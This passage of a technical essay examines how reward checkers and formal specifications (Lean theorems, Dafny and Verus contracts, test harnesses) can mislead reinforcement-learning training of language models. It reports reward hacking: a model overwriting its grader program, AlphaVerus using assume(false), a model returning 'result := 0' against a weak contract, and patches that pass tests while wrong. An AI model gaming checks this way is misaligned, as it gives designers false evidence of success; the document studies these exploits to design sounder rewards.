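NOPO gets less training signal when a checker catches few errors. On olympiad problems, the larger Qwen3-8B flagged only 8.8% of its own wrong answers, and GRPO did slightly better than NOPO. NOPO also does not remove false positives, because some of the probability it takes from rejected outputs can go to wrong outputs that pass.

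It also requires trustworthy rejections. The 100% in the table follows from the definition of a necessary condition, but only if the tests are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. Answer matchers are an even worse fit, as the full stops show. In one audit of 226,000 rejected mathematics responses, 38.5% were correct.

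For answer matchers, it makes more sense to trust acceptances. *StudyBench* (2026) evaluates models with strict matching rules, followed by a language model that reconsiders every rejection. The language model overturned 29% of the rejections, and the rules alone accepted only 30% of the answers that the two stages accepted together. The developers use only the strict rules as a training reward, to avoid rewarding the language model's mistakes. They assume, without having measured it, that the rules never accept a wrong answer.

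### What a formal treatment could add

Designers could start by defining the accepted language with a grammar. For problems with rational answers, it might be:

```
output ::= text "Final answer:" answer
answer ::= sign digits
         | sign digits "/" digits
         | sign digits "." digits
```

Here the sign is optional, the denominator must not be zero, and the text before the marker must not contain another marker. This excludes stray numbers and contradictory final answers. The designers also have to decide whether to allow a final full stop, and can tell the model what they decided.

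The next step is to define equality. Each answer in the grammar denotes a rational number, so 1/2, 2/4 and 0.50 have the same value. Two fractions a/b and c/d are equal exactly when ad = bc, which a program can check using arbitrary-precision integers. The soundness theorem would be that if the checker accepts an output, the output has exactly one final answer and its value equals the reference. Verified parser generators already exist for the reading step. Xin's rewrites could then be stated as laws and proved for every answer, rather than tested on 4,990 of them.

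Matching within a tolerance differs from equality because it isn't transitive. With a relative tolerance of 0.01%, 10,001 matches 10,000 and 10,002 matches 10,001, but 10,002 does not match 10,000. Tolerances are reasonable for measurements, where the specification can state the allowed error for each problem. Daniel Richardson published a proof in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether two formulas in x are exactly equal if they may combine functions such as sine, the exponential and the absolute value. A sound checker for such formulas has to reject some correct answers or require a certificate of equality.

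A strict grammar also rejects correct answers in other formats. This is usually acceptable, because models can learn a format. But if the grammar cannot express the answer to a problem, the model learns nothing from that problem.

Code rewards need isolation as well. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It exploited this in 99.9% of its outputs and solved only 1.2% of the problems on the first attempt. A suitable property to prove would be:

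if two submissions return the same values on every test input, they receive the same verdict

To achieve this, a harness can run the submission in a sandbox, take back only plain data, and compare it in a separate process that holds the expected answers. Printed text and attempts to alter the grader then have no effect. (The property also needs a rule for time limits, because two correct programs can run at different speeds.)

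Even with isolation, the tests may be insufficient. A function that stores the right answer for each test input passes, and the test harness is correct to pass it if the specification covers only those inputs. Whether the designers wanted more than that is a question about the specification. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

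### Where differential testing is the best evidence

For many rewards, nobody can yet write a complete specification. For example, a short answer in ordinary language can be correct in too many ways to list. The best available evidence that a checker works as intended comes from running two independently written checkers on the same outputs and having a person examine the disagreements. The cases that a permissive checker accepts and a strict one rejects deserve the most attention, because they include the false positives that training could reinforce.

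The choice of test cases matters as much as the choice of checkers. In Xin's audit, a test that used only correct answers would have made the string normaliser and the cascade look interchangeable, because they disagreed on only 0.4% of the correct answers that both judged. But they gave opposite verdicts on every off-by-one answer of 10,000 or more.

The cases should also include the trained model's own outputs. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote a separate checker for each theorem, and one of the researchers judged 177 of the trained models' answers by hand. The checkers had accepted 101 of these answers, of which 99 were valid. With a sample of this size, the true share of wrong acceptances could still be as high as about 7%.

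That share can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checking model that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong outputs but only 17% of a strong model's. They recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training.

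## Whether the specification says what was intended

Someone has to write the specification, whether it is a grammar for answers, a theorem statement or a description of what a program should return. If it is wrong, even a sound checker rewards the wrong outputs.

### A theorem that means something else

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives an example of two lines:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
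theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes "+" stand for multiplication of natural numbers. The theorem therefore means 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, so the proof kernel correctly accepts it. The file compiles, passes lean4checker and needs no suspicious axioms. Lean prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

Comparator prevents this by checking that the submitted theorem means the same as a statement in a trusted file. Rute, who proposed an official tool of this kind, noted that it would be useful only if the reference statement was correct.

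Errors in the reference statement are easy to make. Suppose the designers want a proof that √x ≤ x for every real number x ≥ 1, and write the square root as x^(1/2). By default, Lean treats the exponent as a natural number, and division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 becomes 0. Since x^0 is 1, the theorem states only that 1 ≤ x, which was already assumed. A one-line proof earns the full reward, and comparator correctly confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file.

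### Contracts that exclude too little

In Dafny and Verus, the specification of a program is a contract. The precondition (`requires`) describes the inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition (`ensures`) describes what must be true of the output. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, classify contracts by how many outputs they allow:

- A strong contract allows exactly one output for every permitted input.
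- A weak contract allows several outputs for at least one input.
- An infeasible contract allows no output for some input.
- A vacuous contract permits no inputs at all.

No program can meet an infeasible contract, so the model loses rewards but there are no false positives. A vacuous contract, such as one whose precondition requires x to be both positive and negative, lets every program pass because there is nothing to prove. The weakest postcondition is `ensures true`, which every program that finishes meets.

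A contract's strength does not show whether it matches what the designers intended. If the task is to return any prime factor of a number, a weak contract that allows several outputs can be right. A contract that requires the result to be 0 is strong, but it is wrong if the designers wanted a sum.

A program can also bypass a good contract by assuming what it should prove, as AlphaVerus learned to do with `assume(false)`. *TLA-Verus* (2026) lists other ways to do this, including axioms, functions whose bodies Verus doesn't check, and an `assume(false)` wrapped in a macro. Verus still reports "0 errors" in these cases, so the paper's system accepts a proof only after two further checks, one for changes to the task and one for faked proofs.

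Empty contracts also turn up in training data. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in a synthetic Verus dataset had trivially true preconditions and postconditions. It used a language model to judge each task five times and kept the 67 that passed a majority vote. When the model being trained writes the contract itself, an empty contract that verifies could score higher than a meaningful one that doesn't, so *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for `ensures true` or `requires false`.

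### A sorting contract with a missing clause

This Dafny contract for a sorting program looks reasonable:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The specification requires the output b to be in ascending order but doesn't require b to contain the elements of the input a. A program that always returns the empty list therefore meets the specification. The next table adds requirements one at a time and, for the input [3, 1, 3], gives a wrong output that each version still allows.

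| Requirements | Wrong output still allowed |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | [] |
| And the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| And every output value occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| And every input value occurs in the output | [1, 1, 3] |
| And each value occurs equally often in both | None |

The last requirement makes the three before it unnecessary. In Dafny it is written `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. Together with the requirement of ascending order, it makes the contract strong.

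Experts overlook such gaps too. Lahiri describes a contract for a function that finds the elements two arrays share. The contract requires the result to contain only elements that occur in both arrays, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it strong. But an empty list always satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the shared elements.

Verified systems have had similar omissions. In lean-zip, no theorem covered the archive reader. Silva and colleagues describe another omission in IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny, whose specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the faulty system still passed verification.

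### Training against weak contracts

Max Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, shows how training exploits such contracts. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming problems that already had Dafny contracts, and held back 265 more for validation. The model had to fill in the body of each program. The reward had three levels:

- 1 if the program verified
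- 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify
- 0 if it did not compile, changed the contract, or used a known trick such as `assume false`

The model could therefore gain nothing by openly weakening a contract, but it could exploit one that was already weak.

The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at step 430, then fell to 0.539 by step 500, while the training reward reached 0.752. These averages include partial credit, so they are not pass rates. At an average of 0.581, between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. The initial 0.022 could have come entirely from programs that only compiled.

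To find out what the model had learned, Tan read its outputs for five validation problems, logged throughout training. The programs that passed verification were often very short, and the outputs soon settled into the same few templates. One problem, about packing cowbells, had a contract that required only a non-negative result, and the model wrote `result := 0`. Another asked for the area of a farm, but its contract included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called that function.

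The cowbell program is wrong, so its reward was a false positive. The farm program returns the right answer, but rewarding it teaches the model little about solving problems. Five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from either kind of shortcut.

Tan then used a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task on how faithfully its contract matched the description, how much of the solution the contract revealed, and how difficult the task was. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks. In a further experiment on these tasks, a larger model had up to four attempts at each problem and received Dafny's error messages after each failure.

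| Run | Measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, one attempt | Average reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks, one attempt | Average reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered tasks, up to four attempts | Share verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The lower rewards in the second row are consistent with fewer shortcuts, but the tasks also came from different sources and the model had to use a new output format. The 9.7% and 31.1% figures measure different things and come from models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, although the thesis's abstract presents the change as an improvement from training with several attempts. Tan warns against treating the comparison as a controlled experiment. Error messages helped less than the setup suggests, since 87 of 90 logged validation successes came on the first attempt.

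Filtering out the easy but misleading tasks makes the reward more faithful but leaves less to learn from, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of outputs that all receive the same reward. If each attempt at a problem succeeds 30% of the time, 94% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, but at a success rate of 1%, fewer than 8% do.

### Ways to test a specification

One way to test a specification, which doesn't require a program, is to give it wrong answers and see whether it rejects them. Lahiri describes taking test cases with known outputs, altering each output, and checking that the specification accepts the original and rejects the altered version. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) takes harder cases from the programming contest site Codeforces, where contestants submit inputs designed to break each other's solutions. Its tests cover valid and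 invalid inputs as well as right and wrong outputs. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 76.6% of tasks when the tests included only cases a specification should accept, and 57.8% when they also included cases it should reject.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) also reports whether the precondition and the postcondition are each too strict or too loose, which makes it easier to see what needs repair.

Another way to test a specification is to plant faults in a correct program and see whether it still verifies. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied 40 kinds of small change to 794 Dafny programs. A manual review of some of the undetected faults found five weak specifications from real projects. An altered program that still verifies does not prove that the specification is weak, because the change may not affect the output.

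Silva and colleagues resolve this by running both versions on generated inputs until their outputs differ. One of their example programs calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its contract requires only a non-negative result. A version that always returns 0 also verifies. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 rather than 0, which shows that the contract is weak.

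Designers can also mutate the specification. If they delete the multiset clause from the sorting contract and every test still gives the same result, the tests never depended on that clause.

Designers can also try to prove consequences they expect. For a task with only one right answer, the contract should determine the output. Silva and colleagues check this with a Dafny method that calls the program twice on the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny checks the assertion using only the program's contract, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract allows a single output. They then add `assert false`. If Dafny proves this too, the assumptions contradict each other and the contract is vacuous.

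Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 methods from two benchmarks and certified 587 contracts as strong and 3,323 as weak. In the human-labelled benchmark, the certificates contradicted 20 of 218 labels, 19 of them on contracts that annotators had considered strong. In the other benchmark, 70.2% of the supposedly strong contracts in single-method files turned out to be weak. The original labels were meant to record whether a contract matched the task description, so a disagreement isn't always a labelling error. But a weak contract cannot fully capture a task that has only one right answer.

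A language model can also translate a specification back into ordinary language so that a person can compare it with the original request. The faulty sorting contract becomes "return a list in ascending order", which makes the missing clause easier to notice. But a model that recognises a sorting problem might add the missing clause to its translation and hide the fault. Models also miss errors when they judge specifications directly. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that tests by Agarwal and colleagues had shown to be wrong, it approved 49 of them.

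People may find concrete examples easier to judge. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user about them. For a program meant to return the elements shared by two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In a study with 15 professional developers, such questions raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%.

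If a trusted specification already exists, software can compare a new one with it. *VERINA* (2025) tries to prove that each generated Lean specification matches a reference and uses tests where the proof attempt fails. *Re:Form* (2025) rewards a model for writing Dafny contracts at least as strong as the reference. Both methods depend on the reference being right.

### How well models write specifications

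Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write Verus specifications for 581 programming problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8%, two other commercial models on 57.8% and 51.1%, and three open-weight models on 21.5% to 25.5%. Many of the weaker models' specifications did not compile, so the scores partly measure familiarity with Verus. But stating what a program should do can be harder than writing the program. Of the problems GPT-5.3-Codex specified wrongly, 187 could be compared with its Python code, and it had solved 153 of those.

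*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower best score of 28.05%, on 164 tasks in Rocq. To pass, a specification needed a formal proof that it accepted every correct test case. When Yang and colleagues applied this requirement to specifications written and reviewed by people, only 30.49% passed. The low scores therefore reflect the ability of the model that wrote the proofs more than the quality of the specifications.

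Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, asked three models to write specifications from a problem description and a faulty C program, without mentioning the fault. A faithful specification should make verification fail. Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs.

In 185 cases across the three models, the faulty program passed verification. Wang and colleagues attribute 74 of these to weak specifications and 111 to specifications that followed the program's faulty behaviour. A reward designer should therefore be wary of deriving the specification from the program it is supposed to judge. But hiding the program, so that the models saw only the description and the function's signature, lowered the share of specifications that verified on correct programs from 18.5% to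 9.3%.

### What likelihood leaves out

A likelihood reward also has a specification, which is to predict the data well. Karwowski and colleagues show that the expected reward of a normalised program depends only on how close its data distribution is to the true one. Two programs with the same data distribution therefore get the same reward, even if their accounts of how the data arose are incompatible.

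Suppose x is the fall in a barometer reading and y is the strength of the storm that follows. Both are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Three programs describe these data equally well (N(m, s) is a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s):

| Account | Program | Average y if someone sets x to 2 by hand |
|---|---|---|
| The barometer causes the storm | x from N(0, 1), then y from N(0.8x, 0.6) | 1.6 |
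| The storm causes the reading | y from N(0, 1), then x from N(0.8y, 0.6) | 0 |
| Air pressure z causes both | z from N(0, 1), then x and y each from N(0.89z, 0.45) | 0 |

All three programs are normalised and, apart from rounding in the last row, give every pair (x, y) the same density, so further observation will never separate their scores. But the first program predicts that moving the needle by hand will change the weather.

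Designers can correct this fault with different data. If someone sets the barometer by hand and records the storms that follow, the first program will predict those storms badly. Karwowski and colleagues mention inferring causal structure as one possible use of program synthesis, and for that use the choice of data is part of the specification.

Other scientific aims are harder to express through the data. Early in an epidemic, exponential growth and growth that later levels off look almost identical, so held-out data from the same weeks barely distinguish them. The likelihood also doesn't directly measure whether people can understand an explanation or whether it connects to established theory. Designers could add a term for each of these aims, but each new term might itself be specified incorrectly.

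### Can intent be written down in full?

Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. A second specification used to check the first would itself need checking. The user's intention may also be incomplete. Someone who asks a program to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] might want [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and may not have thought about the difference until asked. Some goals, such as giving a helpful explanation, have no agreed definition.

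The case for writing specifications anyway is that people can review them more easily than programs. The complete sorting contract has two clauses, while a fast sorting program can run to hundreds of lines, and a model in training writes thousands of different programs. Reviewers need to read the contract only once, and correcting a mistake in it corrects the reward for every later program. Lahiri similarly argues that a single well-chosen invariant, a property that must always hold for a data structure, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

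This reply is convincing for sorting, but less so for systems with long specifications. Even short specifications can mislead, as x^(1/2) and the contract for shared elements did. A short specification is practical to review carefully, but designers still need to test it with wrong answers, preferably including some found by a model trained against it.

A specification can also be useful without capturing the whole intention. The requirement that M equal one doesn't cover causes or explanations, but it rules out every program that raises its score by inflating its total data mass. Designers can state such partial requirements precisely and leave the rest to human judgement, as long as they don't treat a passing score as evidence that the program meets the whole intention.
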